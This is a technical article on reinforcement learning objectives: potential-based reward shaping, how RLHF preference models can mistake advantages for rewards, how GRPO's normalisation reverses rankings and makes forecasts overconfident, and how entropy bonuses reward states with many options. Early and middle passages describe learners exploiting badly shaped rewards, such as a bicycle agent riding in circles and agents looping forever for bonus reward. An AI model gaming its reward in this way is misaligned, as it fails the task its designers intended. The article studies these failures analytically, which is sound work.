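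This is an example of *potential-based shaping*, introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Shaping means adding rewards that guide a learner towards a distant goal, and it can backfire if done carelessly. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's slides on the 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simpler example, in which the reward is −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step forward makes the reward 2 for a step forward and −1 for a step back. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of 1 each time, so an agent that does this forever can get more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

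The remedy is to add only terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is called the potential of state s. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back subtracts 3 from the reward as well as the usual 1. A step forward and then back therefore subtracts 2 in total, as it did before the shaping.

To see why this works in general, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting the later ones:

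[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel, regardless of the number of steps. If the potential is zero wherever the task can end, the first term on the right is also zero, and every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), because the starting state doesn't depend on the policy. In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

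The condition on final states is necessary. In the left room, if taking the 2 led to a final state with a potential of 9 and taking the 10 led to one with a potential of 0, the agent would prefer the 2.

The same cancellation works from any starting state. As Klassen notes, shaping changes every policy's action values to Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and its state values to V(s) − Φ(s). The difference between them, the advantage, is therefore unchanged, and a slightly suboptimal policy remains suboptimal by the same amount.

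In some cases, adding a shaping reward is equivalent to changing the learner's initial value estimates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2003 proof of this by Wiewiora for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated action values. A learner that receives shaping rewards and starts with zeros in its table makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping and starts with the potential Φ(s) in every entry for state s. The two also behave alike if their rule for choosing actions is unaffected by adding a constant to all the values in a state. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping in practice depends on the initial values and the task's own rewards, and that shifting the potential can increase that benefit.

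Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of transformation is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Subtracting the room average is one of these other kinds. With no discounting, the two rooms would need the same potential because entering either one adds nothing to the reward, but they would need different potentials because leaving subtracts 6 in one room and 3 in the other. Such a term can still be harmless in a particular task, as it was with the original payoffs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

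### The optimal advantage as a reward

One natural potential is V*(s), the value of each state to an agent that acts optimally from there on. The average shaped reward for an action is then

E[r + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

This is the *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for the others. It equals the original reward plus a potential-based term, so using it as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It also makes learning easy, because the best action always has the highest immediate reward. However, *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that V* is known only once the task has been solved. Designers can use a rough estimate instead. In one grid task in Klassen's slides, each step has a reward of −1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

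In the two-room task, the optimal advantage is 0 for the left door and −5 for the right door, because going right earns 5 instead of 10. The table shows the total undiscounted reward for the best plan through each door under five different reward functions.

| Reward | Left, then 10 | Right, then 5 | Left, after the 2 rises to 10 | Right, after the 2 rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
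| Payoff minus the room's average | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Payoff minus the room's best payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Advantage over choosing at random | 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

Subtracting the room's best payoff instead of its average doesn't help, because it leaves the agent indifferent between a plan that pays 10 and one that pays 5. The second and third rows lack a score for the choice of door. The last row adds one and still uses room averages. An agent that chooses at random expects 4.5 before choosing a door, 6 after going left and 3 after going right, so the left door scores +1.5 and the right door −1.5. The gap between the two plans is then 5, as it is with the plain payoffs.

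Marklund and Van Roy (2024) prove in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that rewarding an agent at every step for its advantage over any fixed policy doesn't change how the agent's policies rank. Each policy's score drops by the same amount, the fixed policy's value. The comparison policy must stay fixed because a policy's advantages over itself always average zero, so an objective that scored every policy against itself would rank them all equal.

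The environment also has to stay fixed. Suppose someone swaps the rooms, so that the left door leads to the 5 and the 1, but the agent keeps its old advantages as rewards. The left door still scores 0 and the right door −5, so the agent goes left and gets 5 when it could have had 10. Keeping the payoffs and the potential separate avoids this. With the old potentials of 10 and 5 for the two rooms, entering the better room still gives 5 more reward than entering the worse one, whichever door leads to it.

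### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

An agent can end up with advantages as its reward by accident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and an algorithm fits a score g for each step to their answers. It assumes that

P(person prefers segment 1) = logistic(total g in segment 1 − total g in segment 2),

where the logistic function turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability near 1. Most methods then treat g as the reward. This assumes that people judge a segment by its *partial return*, the reward collected within it.

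In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the segment's actions fell short of the best ones available. In one of their examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but stops before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because only the scrape lowers the reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second. In comparisons they collected from online workers on a grid-based delivery task, regret predicted the answers better than partial return did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to better policies.

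The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action and that they prefer a good decision to a lucky one. They would therefore mark down a winning lottery ticket if buying it was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

If people do judge by regret, g approximates the optimal advantage, and an algorithm designed to use a reward function will wrongly treat g as one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the highest reward in every state is 0, the optimal policies are those that always take an action with a reward of 0. This is because no policy can total more than 0, and always taking such an action achieves that total. Exact optimal advantages meet this condition,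 so mistaking them for rewards does not harm the optimal policy.

The learned advantage of the best action is usually not exactly zero, and the comparisons often cannot correct this. When both segments have the same length, adding a constant to every step's score leaves the difference between their totals unchanged, so the predicted answers stay the same. But it can change what the agent does. Suppose the goal is ten steps away, and a nearby exit ends the task in one step with an optimal advantage of −5. With exact values, walking to the goal totals 0 and leaving totals −5. If every score is 1 too low, walking totals −10 and leaving totals −6, so the agent leaves. If the scores are too high, the agent may never finish. When each step has a reward of −1, stepping away from the goal and back has advantages of −2 and 0. If 2 is added to each score, every round trip adds 2 to the total.

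Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using simulated people who judged by regret. They compared agents that used the learned advantages as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the result matched a prediction based on loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If some loop has a positive total advantage, the agent that uses advantages as rewards never finishes, and if every loop has a negative total, it always finishes. Either outcome can be right or wrong, depending on the task.

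The scores do have one advantage as rewards. In another test on 100 grid worlds, Q-learning learned faster from them than from the true reward, because the immediate score already contained much of the information about later consequences.

A designer could force the highest score in every state to 0 by subtracting the maximum. In the 90 grid worlds, this removed all differences between the two kinds of agent. Knox and colleagues advise against it because, if people had judged by partial return, g would be a real reward and the subtraction could change the optimal policy, as the third row of the table shows. They suggest instead extending the segments with steps after the end of the task, all with a reward of 0, so that the comparisons contain a fixed reference point. This moved the highest scores closer to 0 but not all the way.

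*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also provides some evidence from real people. Researchers trained people to judge by regret, and an algorithm that assumed partial return still learned good reward functions from their answers. Adding comparisons that help fix the constant led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

Mistaking an advantage for a reward matters less for language models, at least as developers trained the systems that Knox and colleagues discuss, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. Each comparison was between single replies, and developers trained the models to raise the score of each reply separately, without adding up scores over a conversation. An agent should use an advantage in the same way, so the same code is correct whether the score is a reward or an advantage. If a developer did add up the scores over several turns, a constant included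 in every score would reward or penalise longer conversations.

### When the person has false beliefs

People who judge by regret compare an action with what they think was the best alternative, and they may misjudge where the alternatives lead. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure on a grid quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers segments where it moves left. An algorithm that treats these answers as advantages, and assumes the person knows the grid, infers that moving left is rewarding in itself. The trained robot then keeps pushing against the left wall.

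Their proposal is to model people as judging by the *bootstrapped return*:

(total reward in the segment) + V(final state),

where V is the person's own estimate of what will follow. The algorithm learns the reward and V together. The false belief shows up as a high V at the left edge, and the reward still says only that the treasure is good and delay is bad. The two are separable because V counts once, at the end of a segment, whereas rewards count at every step. Marklund and Van Roy prove that any reward function and V that fit all of a person's comparisons give the right reward function, on two assumptions. The person's goals must be expressible as rewards, and the person must compare segments by imagining the same kind of future after each.

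They tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot to reach the same corner. One knew the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. Using segments of three states, the algorithm recovered nearly the same reward from both people's answers after about 15,000 comparisons each. Learning was slower when V was large relative to the reward, and faster when both segments ended in the same state, because V then cancels.

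When actions have deterministic outcomes, a segment's regret is V*(first state) minus its bootstrapped return, computed with V* instead of the person's estimate. Two segments that start in the same state therefore rank the same way under both measures if the person's estimates are correct. But omitting V*(first state) matters if an algorithm mistakenly uses the bootstrapped return as a reward. Suppose the agent in the two-room task can also wait in the left room. A step of waiting has an optimal advantage of 0, because the 10 is still available, but a bootstrapped return of 10. An agent that received a reward of 10 for every step of waiting would never take the payoff.

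Marklund and Van Roy show that an algorithm that assumes people judge by partial return can learn the wrong reward if they judge by bootstrapped return, even when their beliefs are correct. Suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5, but the first appears mostly in segments that end in a state worth 1 and the second mostly in segments that end in a state worth −1. People will prefer the first kind of segment, because its bootstrapped return is 1 and the other's is −0.5, so the algorithm may assign the first action a higher reward.

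The bootstrapped model is the safer of the two assumptions because it also works for people who judge by partial return, with V equal to zero everywhere. It doesn't solve the problem for people who judge by regret. Any of the three models recovers a reward that ranks policies correctly in that environment if these people's beliefs are correct, but none reliably does if their beliefs are false. Which case applies depends on how people make these comparisons, and Marklund and Van Roy's experiments used only simulated people.

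## Group-relative scoring: when rescaling the comparison changes the objective

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scores each sampled answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 10, 8 and 1, the mean is 6.33 and the standard deviation is 3.86, so the scores are 0.95, 0.43 and −1.38. If all the rewards are equal, every score is zero. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the scores, so a designer doesn't have to adjust the step size to the scale of the rewards.

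Subtracting the mean affects only the size of the training step, but dividing by the standard deviation can affect which answer training favours and how much each question counts.

### Subtracting the mean

The mean reward of a group of G answers includes the reward of the answer being scored, so subtracting the mean gives, on average, that answer's advantage times (G − 1)/G. This factor is 1/2 in groups of two and 7/8 in groups of eight, and a larger step size cancels it.

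A bonus for answers that differ from one another is an exception, because each answer then affects the rewards of the others. Subtracting the mean cancels such a bonus in groups of two, and only part of it survives in larger groups. Gao and colleagues calculate that a bonus based on pairwise differences keeps a third of its size in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight, and that the share stays below one half at any group size. If the bonus is symmetric, the designer can compensate by tripling it in groups of four, but no multiplier works in groups of two.

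### Groups of two: counting wins

In a group of two, the division leaves only a score of +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse one, so an answer's expected score is its chance of winning the comparison minus its chance of losing.

Vojnovic and Yun point out that *Nash learning from human feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2024) maximises the same thing apart from constants. In that method, two copies of a policy play a game in which each writes an answer. A policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer, adjusted by a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The goal of training is the equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time once the penalties are counted. How well an answer does depends on which answers it is compared with. This is deliberate, because the method has only people's pairwise preferences to work with, whereas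 GRPO starts with numerical rewards and discards their sizes.

Suppose a question has two answers. Answer a always gets a reward of 3. Answer b gets 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, so it averages 4. In a direct comparison, a wins 60% of the time. If the model samples both equally often, half of a's comparisons are ties with another a, so its expected score is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +0.1. The expected score of b is −0.1, so training favours a even though its average reward is lower.

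Another answer, c, always receives a reward of 5. It beats a every time but beats b only 60% of the time. The table gives the expected scores in groups of two when the model samples all the answers equally often.

| Answer | Average payoff | Score without c | Score with c | Mean only, without c | Mean only, with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| b | 4 | −0.10 | −0.13 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
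| c | 5 | not available | +0.40 | not available | +0.50 |

Adding c reverses the order of a and b. If the formula only subtracts the mean, b stays 0.5 ahead of a on both menus.

The reversal can also occur when sampling is unequal. The score of a exceeds the score of b by 0.2 minus the probability of c, so b ranks above a whenever c's probability is greater than 0.2. Training raises that probability because c wins most of its comparisons.

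The reversal can also appear in the trained model's choices. GRPO penalizes departures from a reference policy, which keeps every answer's probability above zero. Vojnovic and Yun derive an equation for the policies at which training can settle. This example uses a reference policy that treats the answers equally and a penalty weight of 0.04, a common software default. When only a and b are available, the equation gives probabilities of 91% for a and 9% for b. When c is also available, they are 1.4% for a, 5.8% for b and 92.8% for c. The odds of a over b fall from about 10:1 to about 1:4, although neither answer's payoffs have changed.

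### When the division preserves the ranking

The reversal in this example requires an answer whose reward is random. In a group of any size, raising one answer's reward while holding the others constant never lowers that answer's score. An answer whose reward is always 4 therefore scores above one whose reward is always 3, whatever else the model samples. The size of the gap between their scores can still change. In groups of two, only the order of fixed rewards matters, so training would respond the same way if the better answer's reward were 400.

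Rewards of 0 and 1 are also safe, even when they are random, as long as each answer's reward is independent of the others. With the other answers' rewards fixed, an answer scores higher if it earns 1 than if it earns 0. Its expected score therefore rises linearly with its chance of earning 1, which is also its average reward.

Large groups remove the problem for other independent rewards. As the group grows, its mean and standard deviation settle down to those of the policy as a whole, and the expected score approaches

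(average reward of the answer − V) / σ,

where V is the policy's average reward on that question and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards there. Every answer to the question has the same σ, so the division no longer affects their order. In the example, b then scores above a on both menus. But groups of four are not large enough, because without c, a still has the higher score under equal sampling.

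A larger group doesn't help if one random event determines all its rewards. The spread of the rewards then depends on how the event turned out, so dividing by it shrinks the scores more after some outcomes than others.

### Overconfident forecasts

Forecasting has this structure, because every forecast in a group is scored against the same outcome. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability that the answer to a question is yes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A forecast of 70% receives log 0.7 if the answer is yes and log 0.3 if it is no. The forecast with the highest average reward is the true probability.

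Bereket and Leskovec's first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of a yes answer, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table that gave, for each category, the probability of making each forecast from 1% to 99%. They compared GRPO, GRPO without the division, the leave-one-out method RLOO, and PPO, which learns its baseline with a separate value model.

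In the second experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on results from a real laboratory screen. The screen used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells, one gene at a time. The model received a gene's name and 15 marker genes describing some aspect of the cell's state, and had to output the probability that suppressing the named gene would strongly affect that state. The effect was strong in half the examples. Each training group had four answers. The test used genes absent from training.

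Bereket and Leskovec measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between each bin's mean forecast and its actual frequency of yes, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, artificial data | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
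| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Accuracy does not reflect this overconfidence, because it only measures whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. A measure of how well the forecasts ranked yes cases above no cases fell from 0.82 to 0.75 on the artificial data and from 0.72 to 0.69 on the CRISPR data. Clipping the updates, even very tightly, did not change the results on the artificial data, so the division is the only remaining part of GRPO that could explain the overconfidence.

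The mechanism is visible if we separate the groups in which the outcome was yes from those in which it was no. Let p be the true probability, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the typical spread of a group's rewards after a yes and after a no. In large groups, the expected score of a forecast f is approximately

(p/σ₁)(log f − μ₁) + ((1 − p)/σ₀)(log(1 − f) − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average rewards after each outcome. Without σ₁ and σ₀, this would be the true advantage. With them, training treats the event as if its odds were p/σ₁ to (1 − p)/σ₀.

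Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model's forecasts cluster closely around it. Because 1 − f is smaller than f, a small change in the forecast changes log(1 − f) more than log f, so σ₀ is about 7/3 times σ₁. The division therefore weakens the penalty for a failed forecast more than the reward for a successful one. The best-scoring forecast now has odds of 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. If the forecasts move there, σ₀ grows further relative to σ₁ and the best-scoring forecast rises to 93%. This continues until the model reaches the highest forecast available. If the true probability is below one half, the same process pushes the forecasts down.

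Bereket and Leskovec confirmed by simulation that GRPO overrates overconfident forecasts once a policy has concentrated near the true probability. They found the same pattern with the Brier score, a reward based on squared error, and suspect that it holds for other rewards that favour honest forecasts. It does hold for smooth rewards of this kind when forecasts cluster closely around a value q. The expected gains and losses from a small departure from honesty must cancel, so the ratio of σ₀ to σ₁ is about q/(1 − q) for any such reward.

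The ranking of two forecasts therefore depends on which other forecasts the model samples. If the true probability is 70% and the model samples all 99 forecasts equally often, the two spreads are equal and 70% scores best. If it can choose only among 69%, 70% and 71%, 71% scores best in large groups.

### Reweighting across questions

In mathematics and programming, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cannot reverse the ranking of two answers to the same question, but it does change how much each question counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a "question-level difficulty bias" and also describes a bias from dividing by the length of the answer. Its modified algorithm, Dr. GRPO, leaves out both divisions.

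Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what training maximises in this case. If p is the model's probability of answering a question correctly, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). In large groups, the average update for the question is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

Training with rewards that aren't divided by the group's standard deviation maximises the average of p, the probability that the model answers a question correctly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation and instead maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which rises most steeply when p is close to 0 or 1, so an improvement of one percentage point on a question the model gets right 10% or 90% of the time counts 1.67 times as much as the same improvement at 50%.

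That figure is for very large groups, and the groups used in practice are smaller. Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups gives a ratio of about 1.25 for groups of eight. There is no reweighting in groups of two, because two different binary rewards always have a standard deviation of 1/2.

With only one question, the arcsine doesn't change the goal, since raising p raises 2 arcsin √p. It also doesn't change the optimum if the model can learn to answer every question correctly. But a model may have to accept a lower success rate on one question to raise it on another, because the same parameters affect both. Suppose one parameter change would raise the success rate on a question from 50% to 54%, and another would raise it on a different question from 90% to 93.5%. The first change is better for the average success rate, but GRPO with groups of eight favours the second.

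Dividing by the standard deviation spreads the training signal more evenly across questions, but it does not make hard and easy questions dominate training. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds up the absolute scores in a group of G answers and gets 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is now the fraction of correct answers in the group. Without the division, the total would be 2Gp(1 − p). Both totals are largest when half the answers are correct. When 10% are correct, the total is 60% of its maximum with the division and 36% without it.

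Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain average, and expect the best choice to vary with the task. Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for the square root. When they weighted questions in a different training method, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen feedback, √(p(1 − p)) gave better results than p(1 − p).

### The case for dividing

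Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way of choosing the step size. A learning algorithm can safely take larger steps where the gradient changes more slowly. They prove that for binary rewards, the gradient's rate of change on a question is at most a constant times p(1 − p). Questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong therefore allow larger steps, and dividing by √(p(1 − p)) provides them.

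The proof that GRPO converges faster assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer, that the policy has a simple log-linear form, that the algorithm knows the exact gradients, and that training on one question does not affect the others. Under these assumptions, the guarantee for GRPO is better than the guarantee without dividing by the standard deviation if the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, is below 0.4. The standard deviation can be at most 0.5, so the model must be fairly reliable or fairly unreliable on many of the questions.

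The experiments suggest that the division helps under some conditions. Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school-level mathematics problems. The division made no visible difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300, it had raised training accuracy by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, three runs with each method showed no clear difference. The division did help a model of that size on harder problems, but that comparison used a single run.

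If training on one question has no effect on the others, the division can be treated as a step size. It changes how quickly performance on each question improves, but not the level it eventually reaches. When questions share parameters, the step sizes also determine how training resolves conflicts between them, so the division acts as a set of weights. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients for different questions were almost independent at the start of training but became more closely linked as it went on.

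They also propose a variant that keeps the larger steps without the weights. It chooses questions with probability proportional to their standard deviation, then divides by the standard deviation as usual. A question with half the standard deviation of another gets twice the weight in each step but comes up half as often, so the average update points in the same direction as the gradient of the plain success rate. In the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, this variant did slightly better than the other methods.

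This defence covers answers that are definitely right or wrong, so it does not address the overconfident forecasts. The division can also amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when rewards contain random noise, the guaranteed minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If two answers are equally good and a noisy grader gives them 0.50 and 0.51, GRPO assigns them −1 and +1, the same scores it would give a failure and a success.

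### Groups with mixed results

If the answers in a group are all correct or all incorrect, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the remaining groups, which mix correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and training uses groups of eight. About 43% of the groups contain no correct answer. In the mixed groups, the average success rate is 17.6%, so the group mean overstates how well the model does on the question. On easy questions, the mean in mixed groups is too low. Yang and colleagues prove that the bias vanishes when the average includes all groups, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it from the mixed ones.

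They conclude that models learn too little from hard questions. But the average update does not show this when scores only subtract the mean. Groups with uniform results contribute nothing to the update, so leaving them out only divides the average by the probability of a mixed group. In the example, a correct answer in a mixed group scores about 0.79 instead of its true advantage of 0.9, and an incorrect answer scores about −0.17 instead of −0.1. Together, these errors make the average update larger without changing its direction.

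The selection can still change the relative weight of questions. If the algorithm replaces uniform groups with new samples until it has enough mixed ones, questions with a 10% or 90% success rate get about 1.7 times as much weight, relative to those with a 50% success rate, as they would if the uniform groups stayed in the average.

Yang and colleagues propose to correct the bias by keeping a running estimate of the model's ability and using it to weight hard questions more and easy ones less. They report better results on five mathematics benchmarks when they add this to GRPO and related methods. Since the average update on each question already pointed in the right direction, the improvement may come from the greater emphasis on hard questions, which changes the objective.

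## Entropy bonuses: when having more options is itself rewarded

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for spreading probability over several actions, so that it keeps trying different ones while it learns. Within a single state, the odds of choosing one action over another still don't depend on which other actions are available. But if the bonus counts towards the return, it raises the value of states that offer more actions, even when the extra actions are exact copies of existing ones. The agent may then give up reward to reach those states.

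### The softmax policy and the soft value

The *entropy* of a policy in a state is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum, log n, if the agent picks uniformly from n actions. With the temperature τ as the weight on the bonus, the agent maximises

Σ π(a) Q(s, a) + τH(π) = Σ π(a) [Q(s, a) − τ log π(a)].

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, which requires Q(s, a) − τ log π(a) to be the same for every action. If V(s) stands for this shared value, then

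π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

This is the *softmax* policy. Its probabilities must sum to 1, so

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

The expression on the right is a *log-sum-exp*. V(s) is also the highest value the objective can reach, because the bracket in the objective equals V(s) for every action and so averages to V(s). Researchers call V(s) the *soft value* of the state.

The odds of action a over action b are exp((Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))/τ). No other action appears in this formula, so the policy satisfies Luce's condition. The soft value, however, includes a term for every action. At a temperature of 2, an agent choosing from {A, B, C} gets an average reward of 9.39 and a bonus of 1.25, so the menu is worth 10.64, compared with 10 for A alone. The agent would give up to 0.64 of reward to keep B and C available, even though having them lowers its average reward.

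### Two doors and a room of copies

Suppose the left door leads to a single outcome worth 1, and the right door leads to a room with n identical outcomes worth 0.5 each. A maximiser goes left whatever n is. With an entropy bonus, the right-hand room is worth

0.5 + τ log n.

At a temperature of 0.5, this is 0.85 with two copies and 1.05 with three, so with three or more copies the agent values the right-hand room more, even though everything in it has half the payoff. At a temperature of 0.1, this takes at least 149 copies. In general, the number of copies must exceed e^(difference in payoffs / temperature).

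Only the ratio of temperature to reward matters. If both payoffs were five times larger, the room would also need 149 copies at a temperature of 0.5. Pitis concludes that a claim about the right temperature is meaningless without a fixed reward scale.

The agent also chooses between the doors at random, with odds of n to e for the right-hand door at a temperature of 0.5. It goes right 27% of the time with one copy, 52% with three, 79% with ten and 97% with a hundred. Its average payoff falls from 0.87 with one copy to 0.51 with a hundred.

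Without discounting, the odds of the left outcome over any one copy stay at e to 1 however many copies there are. This is the red bus/blue bus problem one step earlier, since each copy has its own share of probability and the probability of choosing the door to the room is the sum of those shares. With discounting, the odds between single outcomes also depend on the number of copies. At a discount factor of 0.9, the left outcome is 2.5 times as likely as the right one when there is only one copy, and 3.9 times as likely as any particular copy when there are a hundred. Pitis leaves open whether IIA within each state implies IIA for whole sequences of actions, but this example suggests that it doesn't when the agent discounts.

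### A bonus in the update or in the return

An algorithm can apply the entropy term in two places. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space*, set out the updates of soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for training simulated robots. SAC trains its critic to predict

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − τ log π(a′|s′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. It then adjusts the policy to raise the average of

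Q(s, a) − τ log π(a|s).

The logarithm in the policy update makes the agent choose more randomly in the current state. The logarithm in the critic's target adds the policy's entropy in the next state to the value of the current action, and later updates carry it back to the values of all earlier actions. Only the term in the critic's target makes the agent value an action more for leading to states where the policy has high entropy.

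Some algorithms leave that term out and add entropy only to the loss for the current state. In the two-door example, the right-hand room is then worth 0.5 for any n, and the agent goes right 27% of the time. Earlier choices can still depend on inferior options, because the agent sometimes takes them. At a temperature of 2, a room with only A is worth 10, while a room with A and B is worth 9.46. The extra randomness therefore makes the agent slightly prefer rooms without inferior options, whereas a bonus in the return has the opposite effect.

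For a language model, each word is an action. An entropy bonus counted in the return would favour early words that leave many plausible continuations, whereas a bonus in the loss would only spread probability more evenly over the options for each word.

### Why greedy action does not remove the effect

Developers often switch off the randomness after training and have the agent take the action with the highest value, but the action values still contain the bonus. With three copies and a temperature of 0.5, the soft value is 1 for the left door and 1.05 for the right, so a greedy agent always goes right and gets 0.5. An agent that kept randomising would average 0.74, because it would still go left almost half the time.

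The possible loss does vanish as the temperature falls. A log-sum-exp over |A| actions is at most the largest action value plus τ log |A|. If g is the greedy action, then

V(s) ≤ Q(s, g) + τ log |A|.

Q(s, g) is a reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, so the same inequality applies there, and at every later step. The soft value therefore exceeds the greedy policy's true return by at most τ log |A| (1 + γ + γ² + …). It is also at least as high as the best possible return, because the agent could follow an optimal policy and collect no bonus. Together these give

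best return − greedy policy's return ≤ τ log |A| / (1 − γ),

where |A| is now the largest number of actions in any state. Pitis gives the same bound for the softmax policy, and shows that lowering the temperature never reduces that policy's true return. The bound can be loose. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 139 times the temperature.

As the temperature τ falls, the actual loss usually shrinks much faster than the bound. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, study a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy, which is equivalent to an entropy bonus if the reference is uniform and every state has the same number of actions. They prove that the loss falls roughly in proportion to e^(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the smallest gap in value, across all states, between the best action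 and a suboptimal one. In the two-door problem with three copies, halving the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 similarly cuts the softmax agent's loss about 145-fold, from 0.0099 to 0.00007. A greedy agent loses nothing once the temperature is below 0.455.

When two plans have equal rewards, however, lowering the temperature doesn't change the agent's choice between them. In a toy problem from Mohammadpour and colleagues, two actions have equal rewards. One ends the task, and the other leads to a state with n further actions that give no reward. The entropy bonus makes that state worth τ log n, where τ is the temperature, so the agent ends the task at once with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the temperature. It loses no reward, but its choice between equally good plans depends entirely on the number of options. Müller and Cayci prove a related result, that the policy converges to the optimal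 policy closest to the reference as the temperature approaches zero.

### Redundant actions

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent several ways to do the same thing. The agent started in the bottom right corner of a grid of four rooms and earned a reward only by reaching the top left within 100 steps. It could move up, down, left or right, but the action list contained n copies of "right". As n increased, the agent trained with SAC stopped reaching the goal and stayed near the start.

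Every state in this grid has the same list of actions, so the maximum bonus is the same in every state. The copies instead skew the agent's choice of action within each state. Before the agent has found any reward, the bonus favours picking uniformly from the list, so with 35 copies the agent would move right 92% of the time. It would rarely get near the goal, and so would have little chance to learn that moving left is worthwhile.

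Baram and colleagues proposed rewarding the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action. When actions have predictable results, the bonus for an action becomes

−log(π(a|s) + probability of the other actions that lead to the same next state).

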